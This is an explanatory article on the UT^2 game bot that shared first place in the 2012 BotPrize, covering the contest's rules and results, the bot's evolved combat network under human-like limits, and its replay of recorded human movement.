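# The UT^2 game bot and its win in the 2012 BotPrize

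## The contest and its rules, 2008 to 2011

UT^2 is a program that plays the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. Jacob Schrum, Igor Karpov and Risto Miikkulainen built it at the University of Texas at Austin, and its name is squared because the university and the game share the initials UT. In September 2012 it shared first place in the BotPrize, a contest in which players try to tell humans from programs during combat. According to UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012), the two winners were rated 52 percent human, while the human players averaged 40 percent. Those percentages depend heavily on the contest's rules, which changed completely in 2010.

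The BotPrize is based on a thought experiment that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine. Turing proposed asking whether the interrogator can tell them apart, instead of the vaguer question of whether machines can think.

Philip Hingston, a computer scientist at Edith Cowan University in Perth, Australia, adapted the Turing test by replacing the conversation with a video game. A player tries to tell, from the play alone, whether an opponent is a person or a bot, a program that controls a character in a game. In *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, Hingston (2009) claimed less for this test than people often claim for Turing's. He wrote that a bot that passes appears to be a human player, but left open whether it thinks.

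Unreal Tournament 2004 is a first-person shooter in which players see the arena from their character's point of view and run around it, picking up weapons and firing at everyone else. The contest used the Deathmatch mode, where each kill (a "frag") is worth one point and a dead player comes back to life within seconds. The game comes with its own bots, called native bots. Outside programs connect through an interface called GameBots, which sends them data rather than the picture on the screen. They receive a network of marked locations with coordinates, a message once or twice a second while another player is in view, and a message when the bot has run into a wall.

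Game makers have a commercial reason to want bots that seem human. A bot that aims too well is frustrating, and players soon learn to exploit one that always does the same thing. Arrabales and Muñoz, who entered a bot in 2010, wrote that players who meet such opponents usually end up looking for other humans online. *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) cites an experiment with the role-playing game Neverwinter Nights in which everyone played against the computer. The group that believed it faced people reported more immersion and enjoyment, but this is evidence about belief more than about how a bot should behave. Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues saw no clear evidence that human-like behaviour makes a game more appealing in *Assessing Believability*, a chapter of *Believable Bots* (2012). MIT Technology Review's *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (2009) quotes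 Steve Polge, lead programmer at the company that made Unreal Tournament, as saying that humans "can be pretty annoying and obnoxious opponents".

### One judge, one human, one bot

The first BotPrize took place in Perth in December 2008 and stayed close to Turing's set-up. Each match was a ten-minute Deathmatch between a judge, a bot and a human called the confederate. With five judges, five confederates, five bots and five rounds, every judge met every bot and every confederate once. The confederates were computer science students of moderate skill. They had no instructions to seem human and played to win a trophy and $150.

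Hingston altered the game to remove easy ways of telling bots from humans. All characters had the same body and a random name such as "player265", and nobody could chat. Weapons did only 20 percent of their normal damage, so that judges had time to watch their opponents before somebody died. After each match, the judge rated both opponents on a five-step scale from "not very humanlike bot" (0) to "human" (4). A judge could rate both opponents as human, or neither.

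To win the grand prize of A$7,000, a bot had to get the top rating from four of the five judges. This requirement was less strict than it would be in Turing's test, because a judge could give the top rating to both players if both were convincing. In Turing's test the interrogator must pick one of the two, so a real person facing a perfect imitation can expect to win only half the time. If no bot qualified, A$2,000 went to the one with the highest average rating.

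No bot won the grand prize. AMIS, from Charles University in Prague, won on points, with an average of 2.4 out of 4 and two judges fooled. The bot ISC also fooled two judges, and ICE fooled one. All five humans averaged higher than all five bots, but the lowest human average, 2.8, was not far above that of AMIS, and two of the humans would have missed the grand prize. The Texas team's entry, an ancestor of UT^2 called U Texas, came fourth of the five bots with an average of 0.8. One judge noticed it stuck on a wall, and another complained that it never missed with weapons that hit instantly.

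Skill was a poor guide to whether a player was human. ISC got more frags than anyone else in the contest, people included, but finished eighth of ten for humanness. The judges still relied on skill, and it misled them. One marked down a confederate who seemed "too fast and perfect", and several bot makers fooled judges by adding deliberate mistakes to their bots' play. Judging by the comments Hingston collected, the reliable signs of a human were greater aggression, sound tactics and adapting to the judge. Stupid behaviour, such as hopping on the spot under fire, pointed to a bot.

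The 2009 contest in Milan drew 15 entrants, by MIT Technology Review's count, and kept the same format except that some weapons now had effects the programmers did not know in advance. One teleported its victim to a random place, and another froze the victim to the floor for 30 seconds. A person quickly works out that a frozen opponent is an easy target and switches to an ordinary gun. The bots did slightly worse than the year before. Each fooled one judge, and every confederate again averaged higher than every bot. Jeremy Cothran's sqlitebot, which kept a database of places where fights had broken out and returned to them later, won the smaller prize.

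### The judging game

This format was a lot of work to run because the organisers needed separate rooms for judges and confederates, a schedule of rounds, and a pause after each round to collect verdicts. For 2010, Hingston moved the verdicts into the game itself by giving players a weapon that worked only if they correctly identified their target as a human or a bot.

The judging gun replaces the ordinary Link Gun. Every player carries it from the start, and it never runs out of ammunition. Players use its primary firing mode on opponents they take for bots and its alternate mode on those they take for humans. If the shooter is right, the target dies at once and the shooter gains 10 points, as many as for ten ordinary kills. If the shooter is wrong, the shooter dies and loses 10 points. The two modes look and sound the same, so a bystander who sees the target die can tell that the guess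 was correct, but not whether it was "bot" or "human". Each player can judge each opponent only once, and further shots at that opponent do nothing, which stops players from testing a target first and collecting the points afterwards.

If a shooter believes with probability *p* that the target is human, firing the alternate mode scores 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points on average, and firing the primary mode scores 10 − 20*p*. One of these is positive unless *p* is exactly one half, so when the match is about to end, a shooter with even a faint suspicion should score more on average by acting on it than by not judging. Waiting for better evidence scores more if the shooter will meet the opponent again. In *Human-Like Combat Behaviour via Multiobjective Neuroevolution*, Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen reviewed recordings of the 2010 contest and found many snap judgments, right and wrong,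 as well as judges who met UT^2 several times before deciding.

The other weapons worked as usual but did 40 percent of normal damage. There were no longer any confederates, since every human was now both a judge and a suspect. Each match put the five competing bots, one or two native bots and six or seven humans into one arena for 15 minutes. The contest consisted of 12 matches in three one-hour sessions, spread over three maps. The bots had the judging gun too, so their programmers now had to decide when the bots should fire it and in which mode. UT^2 did not handle this very well. The slides *Botprize 2010*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, put its judging accuracy at 45.74 percent, a little worse than a coin toss. The humans ranged from 55 to 79 percent.

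### The scores of 2010 and 2011

With verdicts coming in as gunshots, the five-step scale disappeared. What replaced it is the humanness rating, a plain percentage:

humanness rating = 100 × ("human" judgments on the player) ÷ (all judgments on the player)

In 2010, human players judged UT^2 33 times and took it for a human 9 times, or 27.27 percent. Other bots also judged UT^2 four times, identifying it as a bot each time, but the official figure counts only judgments by humans. With the bots' judgments included, it would have been 9 out of 37, or 24.3 percent.

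To win the grand prize a bot now needed 50 percent. The full results, as Schrum and colleagues give them, were these:

| Player | Humanness rating (%) |
|---|---|
| The seven human players | 80.0, 59.1, 48.3, 47.1, 42.3, 38.1, 35.5 |
| Native bots | 35.4 |
| Conscious-Robots | 31.8 |
| UT^2 | 27.3 |
| ICE-2010 | 23.3 |
| Discordia | 17.8 |
| w00t | 9.3 |

Only two of the seven people cleared the mark the bots had to reach. Their average is almost exactly 50, but the top score of 80, based on just ten judgments, raises it considerably.

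The counts for the bots are also small. The winning entry, Conscious-Robots, which Arrabales and Muñoz had modelled on theories of human consciousness, got 14 "human" verdicts out of 44. UT^2 would have won with 33.3 percent if two of its 24 "bot" verdicts had been "human". At these sample sizes each rating has a standard error of seven or eight percentage points, so the order of the top two means little. The gap between either of them and w00t is harder to attribute to chance.

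The native bots, which came with the six-year-old game and which nobody had prepared for the contest, beat every entry and finished less than a tenth of a point behind the least convincing human. They run inside the game, in its own scripting language. Schrum and colleagues note that this gives them advantages over GameBots in what they can sense, how fast they react and how they carry out their actions, so the interface accounts for some of the gap. Their lead over Conscious-Robots could also be due to chance. But Hingston had hoped that the contest would be a launch pad for techniques that game developers would want to use, and on these figures a developer had no reason to replace the old bots with any of the new ones.

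Neither the native bots nor Conscious-Robots ever fired the judging gun. This is a little odd, because most of the judges who called UT^2 human after several encounters had seen it use the gun, and they seem to have counted that in its favour. Perhaps judges didn't notice when a bot never used the gun, because encounters were short and far apart and no judge saw everything an opponent did.

At a round held in 2011 at CEC, a conference on evolutionary computation, the best score was 30.00 percent. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen compared this with the earlier results in *UT^2*, their slides from that year, and wrote "We're not getting better". They added that the native bots were still ahead.

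### When it pays to look like a bot

In 2008 a confederate had nothing to gain or lose from the judge's opinion. In the judging game, a human player does. If a rival judges the player to be human, the player dies and the rival gains 10 points; if the rival guesses "bot", the rival dies and loses 10. That is a 20-point difference in a competitor's score, so a human who wants to win should try to move like a bot. A bot should try to move like a human, because it gains when rivals take it for one. The scoring therefore pushes human and bot ratings closer together, and a low human rating may mean that the player was deliberately imitating a bot.

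It is unclear how many people did this in 2010. Schrum and colleagues offered it as a partial explanation for the five humans who scored below 50 percent. Togelius and colleagues reported that one player had deliberately exploited the judging rules and had been rated less human than all the bots. In the published ratings, however, the lowest human scored 35.48 percent, slightly above the native bots at 35.40 percent, and all the entered bots scored lower still. Togelius and colleagues also reported that some judges complained that the event was neither a proper game nor a proper experiment.

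The judging game also changed how people normally played. They stood back and watched from rooftops or through a sniper scope, because watching now helped them judge. Some fired the judging gun and missed on purpose to see whether the opponent would react, and at least one judge marked UT^2 as a bot because it carried on as if nothing had happened. In response, the Texas team gave the 2011 version a routine for standing back and observing. In their slides, they asked whether "human-like" should really mean "judge-like", which is a fair question if the aim is to make better opponents for a game without a judging gun.

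Togelius and colleagues proposed that judges watch the game instead of playing in it. Spectators have no score to protect, so they can give their full attention to deciding who is human. But they cannot set traps, such as missing a shot on purpose to see how a player reacts. The researchers tried their approach at a games show in 2010, where 60 bystanders saw short recordings of Super Mario Bros played by five programs and one person. The person got 22 votes for "human", 32 for "computer" and 6 undecided, while the best program got 17 for "human". The person's 37 percent was about what the least convincing player had scored in the BotPrize, and here nobody had any reason to pretend. The figure is rough, because it comes from a single, fairly skilled player and each recording lasted under half a minute.

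The Mario audience was suspicious of humans and bots alike, but people watching a game can also be generous to both. In an older study that Hingston describes, John Laird and John Duchi showed judges recordings of the shooter Quake. The judges recognised humans in 16 cases out of 18 but also took bots for humans in 21 out of 48. A humanness rating seems to depend a good deal on how ready the judges are to say "human" at all, so a fixed pass mark of 50 percent is hard to interpret without the human players' scores beside it.

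## How the bot's fighting was evolved within human limits

To pass for human in the judging game, a bot has to find its way around, fight and use the judging gun convincingly. UT^2 has a separate module for each kind of behaviour, ranked in a fixed order of priority. In every logic cycle, which is one round of sensing and acting, the program checks the modules in that order. The first module whose conditions hold controls the bot until the next cycle.

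For the 2011 version, Schrum and colleagues listed eleven modules. Getting unstuck comes first, because a bot jammed against a wall doesn't look human and can't do anything else. The next three modules fetch a weapon dropped by a dying opponent, an especially valuable item nearby, or a good weapon if the bot has only the basic ones it started with. Judging is fifth and observing is sixth. The seventh module uses the shield gun, an awkward close-range weapon, when the bot has no ammunition for anything else. Ordinary combat is eighth, and chasing an opponent who has gone out of sight is ninth. The last two modules explore the level, by replaying recorded human movement where a recording exists and otherwise by following the game's own map.

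The programmers wrote most of UT^2's behavior by hand, based on what they knew about players. People usually grab a dropped weapon at once if they are near it, so UT^2 does too. It also keeps shooting while it runs for an item or frees itself from an obstacle, which Schrum and colleagues considered essential for a human-like bot. Evolution shaped only the neural network that controls what the bot does in a fight.

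The team wrote its detailed descriptions of the bot before it won, one covering the 2010 version and another the 2011 version. The fullest account of the September 2012 winner is a 2015 poster by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, *BotPrize 2012 Champion*. It lists the same eleven modules as in 2011 and refers readers to the two earlier papers for the rest. The winner may therefore have differed from its predecessors in details that nobody has described.

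### Pretending to play the judging game

On the poster, Schrum and colleagues wrote that UT^2 "pretends to play the judging game", which is accurate for the 2010 version. Its verdict did not depend on how the opponent played. The bot was more likely to fire the judging gun at an opponent it had met often, and more likely to fire it near the end of the match.

UT^2 guessed whether an opponent was human by counting how many humans and bots it had left to judge. It assumed that a match had as many humans as bots, which was roughly true. Each use of the judging gun reveals what the target is, even if the guess was wrong, so the bot could keep both counts up to date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six humans and six bots are playing. UT^2 is one of the bots, so it faces six humans and five bots. After it has judged four humans and one bot, two humans and four bots remain, and the chance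 that the next target is human is one in three. The bot then made a random choice based on these odds. As this method would suggest, its judging accuracy that year was close to 50%.

By the summer of 2012, the bot also responded to other players' judgments. According to slides by Schrum and colleagues, seeing a successful judgment could now prompt it to judge. It also treated an opponent who had judged correctly as human, on the assumption that people judge well.

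The observing module, new in 2011, imitates people's habit of standing back to watch. It takes over when the bot sees opponents it has not yet judged and none of them is threatening it. The bot stands still, or moves closer if they get too far away. If one of them attacks, it fights back. If they keep ignoring it, a value in the program rises until it crosses a threshold, and the bot moves in to judge. In 2010 it had dodged while judging, as it did in combat, but from 2011 it walked towards its target. The team had noticed that people about to use the judging gun worried less than usual about getting hurt, because a correct verdict was worth so many points.

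### The combat network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing them through weighted connections. In 2010 the bot's combat network took in 57 numbers. The program divided the space around the bot into ten pie slices, narrower in front than behind, and gave each slice a number that rose as the nearest enemy in it got closer. Another 22 numbers measured the distance to walls, floors and ceilings along imaginary rays, and one more ray registered whether a player was in the bot's crosshair. The others included whether the bot was taking damage, whether its opponent was shooting, what weapon the bot was holding and what items lay nearby. After the contest, the team discovered that the organisers' version of GameBots had disabled all the rays, leaving 23 of the 57 inputs stuck at zero.

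The bot advanced on its opponent, retreated, circled left or right, went to the nearest item or stood still, depending on which of these movements had the highest network output. Other outputs controlled whether it jumped, whether it shot and which firing mode it used. From 2011 a fixed rule controlled shooting instead, so the bot fired whenever it had a target.

Most of these movements are defined relative to the opponent, and the bot is supposed to face the opponent throughout. This makes it look interested in the opponent whichever movement the network chooses. In 2010, a bug made the bot look at items it went for in the middle of a fight, and sometimes shoot at them, which got it marked as a bot on several occasions.

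Neuroevolution trains networks without examples of good moves. A population of networks plays the game, and the program replaces those that do badly with randomly altered copies of those that do well. UT^2's networks started with only a few connections, which ran directly from inputs to outputs, so most of the sensor data had no effect at first. Mutations then changed the weight of an existing connection, added a connection, or inserted a new node into the middle of a connection. Some of the added connections carried a signal over to the next time step, which gave the network a simple memory. The team did not combine parts of two parent networks, because early trials and other research suggested that this might do more harm than good.

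### Choosing between networks with several goals

Deciding which networks do well is hard when the goals conflict. A bot that charges at everyone will probably deal more damage than a cautious one, but also take more. The Texas team used NSGA-II, a selection algorithm that keeps the goals separate and compares candidates by Pareto dominance. Combining the goals into a single score would have required someone to decide in advance how much weight to give each.

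Write the scores of two networks as *v* and *u*, with one number for each goal and higher numbers better. (For something that should be low, such as damage received, multiply by −1.) Then *v* dominates *u* if

*v*ᵢ ≥ *u*ᵢ for every goal *i*, and *v*ᵢ > *u*ᵢ for at least one goal.

Here are three networks with invented scores:

| Network | Damage dealt | Damage received | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
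| A | 300 | 200 | 10 |
| B | 250 | 150 | 8 |
| C | 240 | 180 | 12 |

B dominates C because it deals more damage, takes less and bumps into fewer things. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A deals more damage but B takes less and bumps into fewer things. A does not dominate C, because A takes more damage. The Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network dominates, is therefore A and B.

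In each generation, NSGA-II creates as many mutated children as there are parents and pools the two groups. It removes the Pareto front of the pool as the first layer, then the Pareto front of what remains as the second, and so on. In the example, A and B form the first layer and C the second. The layers go into the next generation in order until one is too big for the places left. To preserve networks that play in different ways, the algorithm fills those places with the networks from that layer whose scores are most isolated from their neighbours' scores, starting with the ones at either extreme on any goal.

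An earlier project shows such differences. In *Multi-objective Neuroevolution of NPCs*, Schrum (2008) evolved monsters that fought a player armed with a bat. In some runs, the monsters learned to use one of the group as bait, which backed away while the others caught up with the player from behind. In other runs, they learned to rush the player again right after a hit, which was riskier but wasted less time.

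### The runs of 2010 and 2011

For the 2010 bot, Schrum and colleagues used six goals: high damage dealt, high accuracy, low damage received, few collisions with the level, few collisions with other players, and behavioural diversity. To measure diversity, the program fed the same random inputs to every network and favoured those whose outputs differed most from the other networks' outputs. The diversity goal was meant to stop the population from settling early on one mediocre way of fighting.

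Each network fought five copies of Hunter, a simple scripted bot that rushes at its opponents. The team would have preferred the native bots, but its software could not yet easily include them. A population of 20 networks evolved for 60 generations, both small numbers for this kind of work. Matches grew from 100 to 500 seconds as the networks moved through five levels, the last three of which were the contest's own maps. One match per network in each generation comes to about 89 hours of play, so it is understandable that the team stopped there.

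Six goals were probably too many. If scores on different goals were unrelated, one of two networks would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three goals (2 × ½³), but only 1 time in 32 with six. Real scores are related, so these figures are only a guide. But when few networks dominate each other, most land in the first layer, and the algorithm selects them more for being unusual than for being good. By the end of the run, the population offered better trade-offs than at the start on all three contest maps, but the final networks did not dominate all of the original ones.

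The 2011 run had just three goals: damage dealt, damage received and collisions with the level. Dropping accuracy was sensible, because the game's way of counting hits had distorted it. For example, each fragment from the flak cannon counted as a separate hit. The opponents were now native bots, one at a time according to the 2012 slides, in a small level where the networks would spend most of their time fighting. The poster gives the same three goals for the 2012 winner.

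The 2011 network also had sensors for what its opponent was doing, such as approaching, retreating or circling. Schrum and colleagues thought a bot might seem more human to a judge if it moved as the judge did, and they expected imitation to also help in combat. They had decided against rewarding imitation directly, because some judges behave stupidly on purpose to test their opponents, and a bot that copied them would fail. The 2011 paper does not report whether any imitation evolved.

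### Limits on moves and aim

Meeting these goals would improve the bot's fighting, but none of them required it to act like a human, except perhaps the goal of avoiding collisions, because the team regarded collisions as typical of bots. The rest of the bot's human likeness had to come from restrictions on what the network could do.

Some rules forbid moves. In the 2011 version, the bot may not retreat with a wall directly behind it, advance when it is already very close, or stand still while somebody threatens it at close range. Other rules force a move, such as sidestepping away from a wall close on one side. In 2010, when a rule excluded the network's first choice, the bot took the move with the next highest output. It also could not jump while standing still, because hopping on the spot looks very bot-like.

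The program aims the weapons instead of the network. It has the target's exact location, so its aim with a gun that hits instantly would otherwise be perfect. To prevent this, the program adds a random error to the point it fires at. The maximum error grows with the distance to the target and with the difference between the bot's velocity and the target's. If the two run side by side at the same speed, there is no error.

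Rockets take time to arrive, so the bot aims them a little ahead of a moving target, as people do. It holds down the trigger of an automatic weapon as long as it has a target, because the network tended to fire in odd, choppy bursts. For most weapons that need charging, the 2010 version had a 25 percent chance of releasing the shot at each time step, so it held the charge for four steps on average.

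The team set these limits before evolution began so that the networks would adapt to them. Suppose a sniper's target is running left at a speed of 4, in arbitrary units. If the sniper runs right at the same speed, their velocities differ by 8. If the sniper stands still, they differ by 4, which halves the largest possible aiming error. Standing still to shoot should therefore improve the network's scores for accuracy and damage, and people with sniper rifles stand still for the same reason.

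This only partly worked in the 2010 contest. UT^2 sometimes stopped to shoot, but usually just for a moment between dodges, whereas judges expected a human sniper to stay put for a long time and pay little attention to anything nearby. A player who stands still is easier to hit, and the run selected against taking damage, so brief pauses may have been the better compromise. Schrum and colleagues called this a case where the bot's behaviour was more effective but less human-like. Because the limit on aim had not made the bot stand still enough, in 2011 they hand-coded a rule that normally makes it do so when sniping from far away or from high ground.

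### Skill and human likeness

The team tested what evolution had contributed in 2010 by comparing the bot with a version that used random numbers in place of the chosen network's outputs. Each version played 30 matches on each of the three contest maps against five Hunter bots. The evolved network dealt significantly more damage and got better scores. But it also took significantly more damage on every map and bumped into other players more often, so it did not beat random choice by the standard of Pareto dominance. Schrum and colleagues attributed this to their choice of an aggressive network from those available.

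The experiment measured skill, but the team did not have people rate how human the two versions seemed. Both had the same modules and the same limits on moves and aim, so a judge might have found the random version nearly as convincing, though it could also have seemed much less so.

People helped choose the network. The team took the three networks with the highest game scores from the final population. All three were aggressive, which the team considered a human trait. They played matches against a native bot and four people, two of whom had helped program UT^2. The team used the network with the best humanness rating in the contest. This selection may have made the bot more convincing, but with only three candidates the choice was limited.

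In the contest, people took UT^2 for human in 5 of 14 judgments on the map IceHenge, 2 of 8 on Colosseum and 2 of 11 on Goatswood. The last ten generations of evolution took place on IceHenge, so the network may have suited that map best. But IceHenge is also wide open, while Goatswood has narrow corridors, where some judges seem to have marked the bot down for brushing against walls as it dodged. With so few judgments, chance could account for much of the difference.

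In 2012 two members of the team gave accounts of evolution's role that seem to conflict. In UT Austin's *UT^2 Game Bot Judged More Human Than Human* (2012), written after the bot won a contest that summer, Miikkulainen said that a network "evolved to be good also acted much like humans do", so the team did not need to add similarity to recorded human play as another goal. Later that month Schrum told UT Austin that a bot evolved only to kill its opponents would end up never missing, and so would not seem much like a person.

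Miikkulainen's and Schrum's remarks mostly don't conflict, because Miikkulainen was talking about networks that had evolved under the limits and Schrum about what would happen without them. Schrum's example is a little misleading for this bot, since its network never controlled the aim, but his general point holds. Miikkulainen, on the other hand, gives the network a lot of credit. The team described the final combat behaviour as "highly constrained" in its slides from that summer, and a bot that must face its opponent, miss at long range and stay put when sniping will look fairly human whatever its network chooses. It is unknown how much the evolved choices made the bot look more human.

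Miikkulainen has since emphasised the limits more. *Neuroevolution* (2025), a textbook he co-wrote with Risi and Tang, among others, presents the BotPrize story as a case study in human-like behaviour, in a chapter on what neuroevolution can reveal about biological evolution. In *Neuroevolution Under Constraints*, the UT Austin slides for his course based on the book, the lesson is that "evolving to win results in unnatural behaviors", and that the bots became more human-like once the team limited their accuracy, reaction times and multitasking.

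The limit on accuracy matches the two earlier papers, but neither they nor the poster include limits on reaction time or multitasking, and the 2010 bot could circle, jump and shoot all at once. The team may have added these limits for the 2012 version, or the slides may simplify what happened. The slides also describe the contest as a match between a judge, a human confederate and a bot, which was the format in 2008 and 2009 but not in 2012, when UT^2 won.

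## How the bot copied recorded human movement

Between fights, a bot has to cross the level without running into things, and UT^2 was not very good at this. Like other bots, it navigated by navpoints, which are marked locations in the level. A typical level has several hundred, and links connect those that a character should be able to walk between directly. The bot planned a route along the links, and the game moved its character from one navpoint to the next.

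Level designers place navpoints by hand, and they leave gaps. On the contest level Colosseum, the narrow hallways leading outward from the centre had none. In one of these hallways, UT^2 would head straight for a navpoint or item elsewhere and run into the wall. It could also get stuck where there were enough navpoints, because a command arrived late, another player was in the way or an explosion threw it off course. A person would see the wall and walk round it, so judges took getting stuck as a sign of a bot.

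The team built the Human Trace Controller to move the bot when it gets stuck. A human trace is a recorded sequence of positions showing how a person moved through a level. The controller looks for a trace that passes close to the bot and makes the bot follow it.

### The recordings

For the 2010 contest, the team recorded student volunteers in Austin who were experienced with shooters as they played the three contest levels. A modified version of the game logged each player's position, direction, velocity and acceleration about ten times a second, or roughly once per logic cycle. It also logged events such as jumps, shots and falls.

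Some of the recordings came from ordinary Deathmatch games, in which two volunteers played with two native bots. In other games the players had the judging gun, in case people move differently when they are also judging. These games produced almost no data for parts of the large levels, so the bot's developers recorded themselves playing in places where it kept getting stuck, such as under a bridge on Goatswood and among the columns on Colosseum. After that, UT^2 got stuck among the columns far less often.

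People move erratically in combat, which would look strange if a bot copied it with nobody nearby. For the 2011 version, Schrum and colleagues therefore had people run around the levels alone, collecting items and exploring as much as possible. They cut each recording wherever the player had died or there was a gap in time or position, and threw away pieces that were too short. The 2012 winner's database also drew on ordinary matches, but the team filtered out traces made with opponents present, according to the poster by Schrum and colleagues.

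### One replay, step by step

UT^2 may get caught on a pillar while running for an item. A trigger fires if the bot is colliding with something, has hardly moved for several cycles, has stayed near the same navpoint for too long, or is too far from any navpoint. The bot then stops whatever else it was doing.

The 2010 version started replaying a trace immediately. The 2011 version usually tried a scripted response first, such as moving away from whatever it had hit. It replayed a trace if the script failed repeatedly, or if the problem was that the bot had stayed too long near one navpoint or strayed from all of them.

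The program then finds the navpoint nearest to the bot. The team had already grouped the recorded positions by their nearest navpoint, so the program only has to search this navpoint's group. Each group is stored in a k-d tree, which repeatedly splits space in two so that a search can discard most of the positions without measuring how far away they are. If each split halves the number left, searching a million positions takes about 20 splits.

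The replay normally starts from the nearest recorded position. If the 2010 version picked the same position twice in a row, it chose a random one from the group instead, which kept it from retrying one bad trace forever.

If its target is too close, the bot reaches it and stops until the next command, and if the target is too far ahead, the bot changes direction abruptly. To help the bot follow the trace smoothly, the program sends two points at a time, and the bot heads for the first and then the second.

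Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bot covers 40 units per logic cycle. The first command sends it to the points 40 and 80 units along the trace. By the next cycle it has reached the first point and is heading for the second, and a new command gives it the points at 80 and 120. Then a slope slows it down, and it covers only 30 units, reaching 70. Once the program has lowered its estimate to 30 units per cycle, it sends the points at 100 and 130.

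The estimate of distance was new in 2011. The earlier version aimed for wherever the person had been after the same amount of time. If the person had moved at 40 units per cycle and the bot managed only 30, the bot would fall 100 units behind in a second. Once it was too far from where it should have been, it stopped following the trace.

When a trace runs out or fails, the program picks another. If traces fail repeatedly or none are nearby, the 2011 version tries random actions such as dodging or running to an item.

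### From escaping to exploring

In 2010 UT^2 used traces only once it was stuck, and a judge might already have noticed that. From 2011 it also replayed long traces to explore the level when it had no opponent or item to go after, which kept it on routes that people had taken. The solo recordings suited this purpose well because the bot was also exploring with nobody in sight.

After the 2010 contest, the team tested that year's controller by comparing three versions of the bot that differed only in what they did when stuck. One carried on as if nothing had happened, one used a simple script and one used traces. Each version played thirty ten-minute games on each of the three contest levels, against two of the simple Hunter bots. The versions with the script and the traces were stuck for about the same amount of time, and both did better than the version that carried on.

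When the bot got stuck, it freed itself sooner on average with traces than with the script. Since the total time stuck was about the same, it must have got stuck more often with traces, perhaps because some led it out of one obstacle and into another. But the results varied a lot between runs, and the team did not show that the difference was more than chance.

Time spent stuck is also a crude measure of how human a bot seems. When the script had no collision to react to, it made the bot jump in a random direction half the time. A judge might find that much odder than a bot following a person's path out, even if both took equally long.

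The second test used the 2011 version of the bot on one level, with ten runs for each of four conditions: no traces, traces only for getting unstuck, traces only for exploring, and traces for both. Schrum and colleagues found that the bot was generally stuck for the least time when it used traces for both. They also thought it moved most smoothly and looked most human-like in that condition, but they had built the bot, and no one else rated how human it seemed in either test.

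### New levels and different senses

The method works only on levels where somebody has recorded people playing. This mattered little in 2010, when the entrants knew the levels beforehand. But Unreal Tournament players can make their own levels, and UT^2 would have had nothing to replay on a new one. Schrum and colleagues called this a major limitation and suggested training a neural network on the recordings to predict what a person would do in a similar place.

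A bot also senses and acts differently from a person. It can access the exact location of every item but has trouble recognising water or reacting to sounds. It sends commands about ten times a second, while the game reads a person's keys and mouse much more often. A trace records where a person went, but a bot may need different commands to follow the same route. On Goatswood, for instance, people could push forward over low obstacles because the game added the small hop for them. UT^2 had to send a well-timed jump command, so it got stuck when it followed the trace.

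Water caused similar trouble because it changes how fast a character moves in different directions. In 2010 the team wrote a separate routine that got the bot out of water as quickly as possible, but people sometimes stayed in the water to hide or sneak up on an opponent.

### Judging movement from videos

Nearly a decade later, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues at Microsoft tested movement on its own in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021). They showed 60 judges pairs of short videos in which a character crossed a game level to a target, controlled by a person in one video and a bot in the other. The bots had learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with points for success) and reached the target reliably. The judges still picked out the person 84 percent of the time against one bot and 77 percent against the other, so a bot can avoid getting stuck and still not look human.

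Devlin and colleagues also trained neural networks as judges. The best told people from bots with 85 percent accuracy, but they were bad at predicting which of two bots people would find more human-like. The Texas team had hoped to use a computed humanness score to rank evolving networks. Devlin and colleagues advised against using their automated judge to reward bots, because the bots could learn to exploit its weaknesses.

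Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, built a bot for the same task that did much better. They penalised it for hitting walls, swinging the camera sharply and moving too slowly, and let it turn by finer angles. Each of 92 judges saw six pairs of videos, and the median judge was right half the time, no better than guessing. For the two earlier bots, the median judge was right 83 percent of the time. Judges mentioned smoothness of movement most often when explaining their choices.

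Milani and colleagues' bot never trained on recordings of people. They made its movement look human by listing what looked wrong and discouraging it, much as the Texas team did with UT^2's fighting. Their test was easier than the BotPrize in one respect, since the judges only watched. But the result suggests that a good part of the benefit of using human recordings could come from removing collisions and jerky turns.

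### Learning from recordings

The recent work most similar to UT^2's replay is also from Microsoft. In *Adapting a World Model for Trajectory Following in a 3D Game*, Bignell, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained networks to follow one recorded path in the multiplayer game Bleeding Edge. The network predicts which buttons to press from what the bot has just seen and done and from the next stretch of the recording. Repeating the person's button presses doesn't work, because small differences add up and the game has random elements such as moving platforms. The training data was 71,940 recordings of one level, about 1.12 years of play.

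Bignell and colleagues also had to decide which part of the recording the bot should aim for. Always choosing the nearest part can trap the bot if the person stood still for a while or crossed their own path. They preferred a rule that moves the target forward only when the bot is close enough to it, so the bot can't go back to an earlier part.

The networks still had trouble with new levels. On a path through a tutorial level that was not in the main training data, the best network typically followed 29 percent of the route before straying. The researchers then trained four networks on 30 recordings of nearly the same path, and three of them followed at least 98 percent of it. Even with much better technology than the Texas team had, the method still depended on recording people in the right place.

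Other researchers have reduced the mismatch in senses and actions by training bots to play from the picture on the screen with a keyboard and mouse. This requires recordings that include the player's key presses, which most gameplay videos online lack, as *Pixels to Keys* (2026) points out. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) released more than 8,300 hours of suitable recordings and reported that their best model played a variety of 3D games at a level competitive with people.

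Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, used 474.7 hours of these recordings to train a small bot for the shooter Quake. Like UT^2, it makes ten decisions a second, but it has no access to a map or its own position. In two batches of 20 two-minute attempts at the first level, it got through the opening area every time but never finished the level. Results on two other levels were mixed, and it finished neither.

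The Quake bot never stood still for more than 3.9 seconds. A smaller model from Yue and colleagues stood still for up to 34.5 seconds on the same level, and NitroGen for up to 19.3 seconds. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues trained NitroGen on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games (*NitroGen*, 2026). These two models had only five attempts each, and NitroGen's gamepad actions had to be converted to keyboard and mouse by an improvised method.

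Malyshau's bot still tended to fixate on nearby walls and water, probably because a small mistake took it somewhere people had rarely gone, so it had few examples of how to get out. Malyshau proposes having a person take over when the bot is in trouble and training the bot on how the person gets it out. The Texas team did something similar when it recorded extra play under the bridge and among the columns.

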